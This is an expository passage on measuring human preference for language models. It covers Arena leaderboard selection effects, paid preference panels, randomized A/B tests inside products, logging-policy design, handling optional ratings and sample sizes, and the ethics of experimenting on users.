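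Companies add another selection effect when they test several unreleased models and publish only one. Singh and colleagues found 27 anonymous models from Meta on Arena's main site between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. They found ten from Google. These counts exclude Arena's more specialized sites, such as the one for models that interpret images, where Meta had another 16.

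Publishing the highest-scoring of several versions of a model is best-of-N sampling applied to models instead of answers, and it raises the published score in two ways. Part of the winner's lead is luck, because every score contains sampling error. The rest reflects a real preference for that version among Arena's voters.

To measure how much luck affects a score, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. With that margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of another Cohere model, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097.

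In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputes much of the paper. It correctly notes that the scores of the identical copies are within each other's margins of error, but a company that runs many private tests can benefit from this kind of error. LMArena's objection to the paper's simulation is stronger. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 100 points from ten variants (another passage gives about 50 points from 20), and LMArena replied that this depended on how much the researchers had assumed the variants would differ.

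Arena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. Even 11 points is more than the gap between the top two models in November 2026. If votes from before the release still count, an equal number of new votes would halve the gain.

New votes don't remove the other part of the gain, and Arena sees no reason why they should, since it thinks helping companies find their best model is good. But "best" means best liked by Arena's visitors, on their prompts, in the battles where they voted. With Llama 4, Meta went as far as entering an experimental version that it had customized for human preference. Arena added the publicly available version separately. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made the customization clearer.

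The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. Arena cites a March 2024 policy in which LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the site, described how companies could test unreleased models anonymously. But Arena's reply also promised that a future version of the policy would state explicitly that companies may test several variants. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address companies choosing which score to publish.

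Some of the rules have since changed. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a privately tested model's score stays "preliminary" until the model has received enough new votes after its release. Companies can still test several variants and receive the results privately, so readers see the winning variant's score but not how many others the company tested.

### Unequal shares of battles

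Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34 percent of battles, compared with 3.3 percent for a model from the startup Reka. Arena responds that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that it reweights the votes to keep the scores unbiased.

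Reweighting can correct the scores, but a model with a tenth as many battles as another still has a margin of error about three times as wide. Companies whose models appear more often also receive more prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of Arena's data and Google 19.2 percent. Models with publicly available weights together received 38.6 percent, close to the 40.9 percent Arena reports. Arena had objected to a figure of 8.8 percent that left out most of these models.

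To find out what the data are worth, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures and compared them with Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o judged the answers to Arena-Hard, whose 500 prompts come from Arena:

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

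Arena objects that no humans voted in this experiment, so it doesn't show how much a model would gain on the real site. The experiment does show that training on a platform's prompts can greatly improve a model's results on similar prompts without improving its general knowledge. Both sides have a stake in the argument, since Cohere enters its own models on Arena and Arena sells evaluations to companies that build models.

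### Paying a broader sample to judge

A platform can recruit its judges instead of waiting for visitors. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) did this for HUMAINE, in which Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, ranked 28 models. The researchers paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, with quotas for 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics, and weighted the results to match census data.

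Each participant chose a topic and sent at least three messages, which went to two anonymous models at the same time. Afterward, the participant judged the models on four qualities and picked an overall winner or a tie. Because judging was part of the paid task, the study largely avoided battles without votes. The researchers removed fewer than 1.6 percent of participants for low effort.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6 percent probability of being the best of the 28. Participants' preferences varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One of Mistral's models ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over, while in Britain it ranked second and tenth with the same age groups. A site with mostly young visitors could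 therefore publish a noticeably different ranking from one with older visitors, and neither site could correct for this without knowing its visitors' ages.

When Petrova and colleagues asked separately which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, 65 percent of the answers were ties, compared with 10 percent for the overall winner. Most people evidently saw no difference in safety during an ordinary conversation, so a vote for the overall winner is unlikely to carry much information about safety.

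The people recruited for the study had all signed up to do paid tasks online, and weighting by age, ethnicity and politics can't correct for other ways such people are unusual. They also had to think of something to talk about, whereas people who use an assistant at home or at work usually arrive with a task. A company can study those tasks by randomizing models or answers inside its own product.

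## Randomized comparisons inside a deployed product

Many products let users pick a model from a menu, and a company could compare the models by how satisfied their users are. Imagine two models, A and B, that differ only in name. Half of the users are lenient and find 90 percent of answers satisfactory. The other half are strict and find 50 percent satisfactory. Lenient users pick A 80 percent of the time, and strict users pick it 20 percent of the time. Even if everyone rated every answer honestly, the log would show these satisfaction rates:

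- A: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%
- B: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%

Either model would satisfy 70 percent of all users. The 24-point gap comes entirely from which users chose which model, so a larger log would make the estimate of that gap more precise without removing it. The company could remove the gap by weighting users if it knew which ones were strict, but strictness is part of the hidden user state U. If the company instead assigns models at random, each model gets the same mix of users, and both score about 70 percent.

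### What chance can decide

Companies can randomize several things, and each design answers a different question. The third column assumes that every user's judgment is on record:

| Design | What chance decides | What the company can estimate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign users to models | Which model a user gets | The model's full effect during the test, including changes in how people write prompts | Some users get a worse model |
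| Assign conversations to models | Which model answers a new conversation | The difference within a conversation | The product behaves inconsistently |
| Show two answers side by side | Which models answer, and in what order | Which answer the same person prefers | It interrupts the user and doubles the computing |
| Show one of several drafts | Which draft the user sees | Satisfaction under any rule for choosing among the drafts | Some users see a draft that the company expects to be worse |
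| Keep a long-term holdout group | Who stays on the old model for months | The combined effect of many updates | Some users wait months for improvements |

Assigning users to models is usually called an A/B test. The software runs each user's ID through a hash function, which produces a fixed, random-looking number that determines the user's group. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes this method for the AI search of RedNote, a Chinese social platform. Each group received 10 percent of live traffic, and all groups ran at the same time, so a holiday would have affected them equally. Nie and colleagues typically used groups of the same size for Meta's AI characters and measured the results over one week. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports tests of 5 to 14 days. Tests this short probably miss most changes in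 users' habits and standards.

The Copilot researchers also checked that each group had received its intended share of users. If a test is meant to split 100,000 users evenly, chance would produce a logged split as uneven as 51,000 to 49,000 less than once in a billion tests. The new model might, for example, crash on old phones before the app records anything, so that people with old phones are missing from that group only. The groups are then no longer comparable, even though the assignment was random.

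A poorly chosen measure can also bias a randomized comparison. Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions released after launch increased both "breadth" and "depth" of engagement. Breadth is how often users were active, averaged over everyone in the group, but depth is the amount of engagement averaged over only those who engaged. Suppose the control and test groups have 1,000 users each. In the control group, 400 users send 20 messages each. In the test group, 400 users do the same, and the new model also attracts 100 casual users who send 5 messages each. Depth falls from 20 to 17 messages, although nobody is writing less. A model that drove casual users away would raise depth. Dividing by all 1,000 users avoids the problem and gives 8 messages per person in the control group and 8.5 in the test group.

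Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, randomly assigned a model to each conversation in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. A developer could get one model in the morning and another in the afternoon, which helps cancel out differences between strict and lenient developers. But if a strong model raises a developer's standards, the developer will judge the weaker model by those standards too. This design therefore can't show what would happen if people used only one of the models for months.

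*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) put side-by-side comparisons into a code editor. Programmers saw two suggested completions, one above the other, and could accept either with a keystroke or keep typing. Accepting a completion counted as a vote for the model that generated it. The order was random, so a habit of taking the top one would not favor either model. The software also held back the faster completion until the slower one was ready, which made the comparison of the code fairer but hid a speed advantage that users would notice in a real product.

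People voted less often when they had to wait longer, so Chi and colleagues paired fast models more often and cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. In three months, 1,642 users received 4.5 million suggestions and cast 11,604 votes, about one per 390 suggestions. The median vote came seven seconds after the completions appeared, long enough to read a few lines of code but not to find out whether they work.

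Randomizing drafts helps a company learn about kinds of answers instead of whole models. An assistant could write a polite letter and a firm letter for each tenant and show the firm letter 20 percent of the time. If the company records that probability, it can estimate satisfaction under any other mix of the two. To evaluate a policy of always showing the firm letter, an analyst would weight each rating of a firm letter by 1 / 0.2 = 5 and ignore ratings of polite letters. The weights stay small because the random choice is between two drafts, not among all possible texts.

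The log has to contain the drafts and the probability of showing each one. Google records every answer shown in AI Studio's comparisons, along with the model and its settings, which is most of what the analysis requires. Randomizing drafts helps only if they differ. If a model's output varies little, four samples might all be polite letters, so engineers may have to request a firm one explicitly.

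If a small random holdout group keeps the old model throughout, a company can measure the combined effect of its updates directly, as long as it also counts people who leave. A series of short tests can't give this measurement. The Copilot researchers decline to multiply the gains from successive tests, because the tests had different baselines, durations and users. The old model stays fixed, so the company can also use it to track changes in users' standards. But people in the holdout group may hear about the new features and switch to a competitor, so the difference between the groups partly reflects what they heard.

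### Choosing the probabilities

A company that randomizes drafts has to decide how often to show each one. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out the best probabilities for recommenders. For a single prompt, let π be the policy under evaluation, π₀ the logging policy, y(M) the share of users satisfied by option M, and V the average satisfaction under π. With n ratings and overlap, the variance of the reweighted estimate is

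(1/n) × [Σ π(M)² y(M) / π₀(M) − V²].

The variance of the estimate is smallest when π₀(M) is proportional to π(M) × √y(M). Logging should favor popular options because only the weights of satisfied users add noise; a dissatisfied user adds zero to the estimate whatever the weight.

In one example, 90 percent of users like one item and 10 percent like another. To evaluate a policy that shows the popular item 90 percent of the time, the log should show it 96 percent of the time. To evaluate a policy that shows it 10 percent of the time, the log should show it 25 percent of the time. In both cases, the log gives users a better experience than the policy under evaluation would, and the estimate is more precise than one from running that policy. The formula requires knowing what users like, however, and a company runs the test partly to find that out. With less knowledge, the best choice changes:

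| What the company knows | Best logging policy |
|---|---|
| Neither the new policy nor what users like | Show every option equally often |
| Only the new policy | Run the new policy |
| Only what users like | Show popular options more often, but every option sometimes |
| Both | Make π₀ proportional to π × √y |

For the first three rows, "best" means the smallest worst-case error. Showing every option equally often is safe but can be very wasteful. In a simulation with 10,000 items, the researchers evaluated a policy that showed only the ten most popular. They got as accurate an estimate from 1,000 ratings concentrated on the ten items with the highest predicted appeal as from 100,000 ratings spread over all the items.

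Predictions of what users like contain errors, so Douglas and colleagues recommend moving each prediction toward the average, and moving it further when the predictions are less reliable. They also tested simpler rules in a simulation with 100,000 items and 1,000 ratings. Showing only the items with the highest predictions gave about one-fiftieth of the squared error of softmax, which gives every item some chance of being shown. But users never rate the other items under that rule, so nobody can learn from the log that one of them is good.

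Assistants may not need such elaborate rules when there are only two or three kinds of letter, because showing each equally often wastes little. Predictions based on thumbs ratings could also do harm, because the log would then contain fewer of the plain letters that satisfy tenants but seldom get a click. If the company wants to compare two policies, π₁ and π₂, the same algebra makes π₀ proportional to |π₁ − π₂| × √y. The test then collects no ratings on answers that both policies would give equally often.

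### A small experiment and many reruns

Randomly assigning models overrides users' choices, so companies keep such experiments small, while their logs are huge. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows how to combine the experiments and logs with reruns of each model on stored prompts.

The log alone is misleading even if the analyst looks only at prompts and answers. In the opening example, suppose A always writes polite letters, B always writes firm ones, and tenants in general like both equally. Logged satisfaction would still be 82 percent for polite letters and 58 percent for firm ones, because lenient users chose A. A reward model trained on the log would wrongly learn that politeness raises satisfaction by 24 percentage points.

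Jin and Syrgkanis use the experiment to score answers and the reruns to find out which answers each model gives. Let r*(x, m) be the average satisfaction in the experiment with answer m to prompt x. The value of model a is then

V(a) = average over prompts X of [average of r*(X, M) over the answers M that a gives when rerun on X].

In the earlier example of firm and polite letters, a randomized comparison gives the same 62 percent as reweighting an old log did, but needs no importance weights.

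The result depends on five assumptions:

1. Chance assigns the models in the experiment.
2. A rerun produces answers with the same probabilities as the live model, and the experiment includes every answer that the reruns can produce.
3. The same user with the same prompt and answer would be equally likely to be satisfied in the log, in the experiment and after release.
4. Once we know the prompt and the model, the hidden user state tells us nothing more about the answer.
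5. The prompts in the experiment are representative of those the company cares about.

Jin and Syrgkanis prove that under these assumptions, the experiment and the reruns identify the value of every model in the experiment. The log isn't needed, but it can make the estimates more precise.

Randomization already makes each model's plain average in the experiment unbiased. The theorem is useful in practice because it also lets the company use a rating of one model's letter to help score a similar letter by another model, and estimate which model is best for a particular prompt. The second assumption is the hardest to meet exactly, so in practice the company has to use a reward model to estimate the score of a new letter from similar ones.

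The researchers compared six ways of estimating r*. In the first test, 20 systems summarized 48 difficult news articles and a language model judged the summaries. Simulated readers of four types, with different priorities, supplied the log and the experiment. Each method then recommended a system for new articles, and the researchers measured how far its choice fell short of the best available summary. The table covers 48 combinations of sample sizes and other settings:

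| How the method uses the log | Average rank among the six | Extra shortfall compared with the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Pools it with the experiment, in proportions tested on the experiment | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| Uses only the log | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| Doesn't use it | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Starts from its predictions and corrects them with the experiment | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| Corrects its predictions with pooled data | 4.40 | 24.0% |
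| Uses it only to choose which features matter | 5.62 | 77.6% |

Using only the confounded log came second, so in this test the bias reduced performance only slightly more than the small size of the experiments did. With more randomized ratings, the experiment alone could outperform pooling. With 2,000 logged ratings and 20 randomized ones, the shortfall was 0.0128 for pooling and 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 randomized ratings, the shortfall for the experiment alone fell to 0.0121, while pooling stayed at 0.0128. These figures are noisy. The experiment-only method ignores the log, yet with 20 randomized ratings its shortfall was 0.0170 in the runs with a small log and 0.0140 in those with a large one.

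In the second test, on proposed fixes for software bugs, the best method depended on how fixes were scored. Using the log to choose features such as the size of a fix worked well when the score rewarded those features, but fell behind once the weight on fixing the bug exceeded about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither test used ratings from live users, and Jin and Syrgkanis advise companies to confirm their decisions with a live randomized test.

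### Why longer conversations break the fourth assumption

With a single prompt, the model receives only the text, so a strict tenant and a lenient one who send the same words have the same chance of getting each possible letter. In a longer conversation, the final letter also depends on the tenant's later messages, which depend on who she is.

For instance, a model might first draft a polite letter for every tenant. Lenient tenants accept it, and strict ones ask for a firmer version. Suppose lenient tenants are satisfied with 90 percent of letters of either kind, and strict ones with 50 percent. Polite letters will then score 90 percent in the experiment and firm ones 50, because the models were assigned at random but the tenants' own requests determined which letters they rated. If a new model writes firm letters from the start, an analyst using these scores would predict 50 percent satisfaction,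 but the true figure is 70 if the two groups are the same size.

Reruns have a similar problem, because engineers can have the model write a new first letter but can't see how the tenant would have replied to it. A simulated user could reply, but the simulation would have to reproduce differences between strict and lenient tenants that the company can't observe.

Engineers could instead treat each turn as a separate prompt that includes the conversation so far, and randomly assign a model to each turn. The next answer then depends only on text in the log, so the fourth assumption holds again. This design identifies the effect of one answer after a given history. It doesn't show how satisfied people would be after a whole conversation with a new model, because that model would produce different histories.

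### When rating is optional

The theorem also assumes that everyone in the experiment gives a judgment. If rating is optional, the scores reflect only the opinions of users who chose to rate. Random assignment makes the users of two models comparable, but those who leave ratings may still differ between the models, because the model can affect who leaves a rating.

For two models A and B, a randomized test of thumbs-up rates estimates

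q_A × r+_A − q_B × r+_B.

As with the warmly worded letter, a friendlier model can raise r+ without improving q:

| | Plain model | Friendlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users (q) | 80% | 80% |
| Satisfied users who click (r+) | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Dissatisfied users who click (r−) | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Thumbs-up per 10,000 answers | 80 | 120 |
| Thumbs-down per 10,000 answers | 80 | 80 |
| Positive share of ratings | 50% | 60% |

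The friendlier tone caused the extra clicks. But without assumptions about the people who gave no rating, the difference in satisfaction could be anywhere from about −98 to +98 points. Meta's live test of models trained on heart reactions had the same weakness.

In the OpenHands experiment, users were asked for a rating of one to five stars each time the agent stopped work, but they gave one in only about 5 percent of interactions. Users who rated had sent more messages than those who did not. In one comparison, users rated GPT-5 about 8 percent lower than Claude Sonnet 4 and sent it 32 percent fewer messages in the rated sessions. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues think people gave up sooner with GPT-5. People might also have written less because GPT-5 needed fewer corrections, in which case satisfied GPT-5 users may have been less likely to rate.

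The researchers trained a model to predict ratings from features of a session, such as the user's tone and whether the agent had uploaded its code. They then adjusted the average rating for each version of the agent:

estimate = average rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions),

where λ is larger when the predictions are more accurate. This made the confidence intervals about 40 percent narrower on average. For the improvement from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4, the interval shrank from between −4 and 12 percent to between 2 and 8 percent.

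The method assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population. If they don't, a narrower interval may still be centered on the wrong value. The 40 percent narrowing is also surprisingly large. The predictions correlated with users' ratings at only 0.29, which by the standard formula should narrow an interval by about 4 percent. A 40 percent narrowing would take a correlation of about 0.8. The researchers may have trained the model on some of the ratings they later adjusted, which would make the intervals too narrow.

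A company could instead score answers without relying on users' clicks. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) use a cheap language-model judge to score fresh answers from every model. They also collect trusted labels for a small random sample, which they use to learn how to convert the judge's scores into trusted ones. They then check whether the conversion still works for each new model by collecting a few more labels.

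In a test with 4,961 prompts from Arena and five versions of an assistant, labeling 5 percent of the answers was enough to rank 99 percent of the pairs correctly. The labels also exposed a deliberately unhelpful version that the judge had overrated. Reweighting old answers ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly, even after the researchers evened out the weights, because the old log contained too few answers typical of the new versions. The trusted labels came from GPT-5, so the test shows that a cheap judge can predict an expensive judge's labels. It doesn't show that either judge can predict how satisfied a tenant would be.

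### How many ratings a test needs

Randomized tests of rare clicks have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent responses. Starting from a thumbs-up rate of 1.0 percent, this gives:

| New thumbs-up rate | 1.05% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
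|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses needed per group | 640,000 | 160,000 | 43,000 | 7,700 |

A randomized comparison needs roughly four times as many responses to detect a change half as large. A response here is any answer that a user could have rated, whether or not they did.

A user's clicks on different responses aren't independent, because some people click often and others never do. If each user receives m responses and the correlation between the same user's clicks is ρ, the company needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many responses as it would if clicks were independent. With 20 responses per user and a correlation of 0.05, it needs about 310,000 responses in each group instead of 160,000, which takes nearly 16,000 users per group.

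A test that asks users for ratings needs fewer responses. Detecting a rise in satisfaction from 70 to 72 percent takes about 8,000 ratings per group, which means 40,000 requests per group if a fifth of users answer. The OpenHands tests had at least 150 ratings per version. Judging by how much its users' ratings varied, that is enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 stars, which is a tenth of the average rating of 4.07.

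### Combining random models with random questions

To measure satisfaction, a company can combine three steps:

1. Chance assigns users to the models, and the company keeps counting everyone it assigned.
2. During the test, the product asks for ratings at random moments, with the same wording and the same probability in both groups.
3. After three months, the company contacts a random sample of everyone it assigned, including people who have left.

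The third step can reverse the result, as in this example with 10,000 users in each group:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Still using the product | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| Satisfied, among those still using it | 72% | 76% |
| Satisfied, among those who left | 20% | 20% |
| Satisfied, among everyone assigned | 67% | 59% |

Model B loses more of the users it serves badly than Model A does, so its remaining users are more satisfied. A survey of only the remaining users would favor B by 4 points, although A is 8 points better among everyone who started.

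Some people won't answer. If 80 percent respond in each group, the missing answers leave the difference between the models uncertain by up to 20 points in either direction. The company could narrow this range by assuming that people who don't answer are similar in both groups. That assumption is easier to believe if an outside survey firm sends the request than if it appears in the friendlier model's own chat window. Randomly varying how prominent the request is, as described earlier, would provide some evidence about who doesn't answer.

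The follow-up can also ask about results instead of opinions, such as whether tenants got their deposits back. These answers depend much less on how much tenants enjoyed the conversation. Because the company assigned the models at random, a difference in the share of deposits returned would be evidence that one model's letters work better, even if tenants preferred the other's. People who lost their deposits may still be less willing to answer, so the company needs a high response rate for this question too.

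### Objections to experiments on users

People mostly complain about tests that they can see. In the forum post *Stupid Feature*, a ChatGPT user describes having to choose between two practically identical answers and, at other times, between two wrong ones. *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data* describes having to scroll sideways on an iPad to read both answers because the display cut off the text. A company could fix much of this with a better layout, a limit on the number of requests and a way to say that both answers are equally good or bad. It could also let people opt out, as *Give users an option to opt out of response selection* requests. The company would lose no usable votes by excluding someone who deletes every chat in which a comparison appears.

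Assigning each user to one model avoids these interruptions, but users may not know that they are in an experiment. *Anthropic Is Silently A/B Testing Claude Code's Plan Mode on Paying Users* reports that a developer found such a test in the program's code. Its four variants progressively shortened the plan that Claude Code shows before it starts work. The article criticizes Anthropic for not telling users who pay up to $200 a month. Users also reacted angrily to a pricing test in April 2026, in which about 2 percent of new sign-ups saw Claude Code listed as unavailable on the $20 plan (Fortune, 2026). Willison blames a culture of testing in which companies try even bad ideas in case the results surprise them.

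Companies can reply that they change their products all the time without asking users. A test on 2 percent of users exposes fewer people to a bad change than a full release would, and it is more likely to reveal the damage. This is a good argument for testing a change that the company intends to release. It is weaker for changes that the company already expects to be bad, and it doesn't help a programmer whose tool has changed in the middle of a project.

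A company can ask users for consent and still compare models fairly among those who agree, as long as it asks before randomly assigning them to groups. The result may not apply to those who refused. If users can withdraw only after trying the new model, dissatisfied users may leave one group faster than the other, so the company has to follow up with those who leave. Consent to an experiment is also separate from consent to training. OpenAI lets users keep new conversations out of training, but a user who has done so might still object to being given an experimental model.

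Academic projects offer some precedents for ethics review and user consent. A university ethics board reviewed Copilot Arena, whose users could limit how much of their code the researchers collected. OpenHands users had agreed to have statistical data collected and analyzed.

Safety is a more serious concern, because a test can harm people before anyone notices. Meta releases new versions of its AI characters only after automated checks and testing by people who try to make the model misbehave. A company can also randomize only among acceptable drafts, for example by varying the tone of a letter but not the notice period.

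Live tests are a poor way to find rare harms. In the study of Claude conversations described earlier, about 1 in 6,000 had severe potential to lead users to act against their own values. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 141,000 conversations per group. By then, about 47 conversations with the new model would have had that potential, compared with about 24 with the old one. Engineers can look for such failures beforehand with artificial prompts, which they can run as often as they like without exposing users to the answers.
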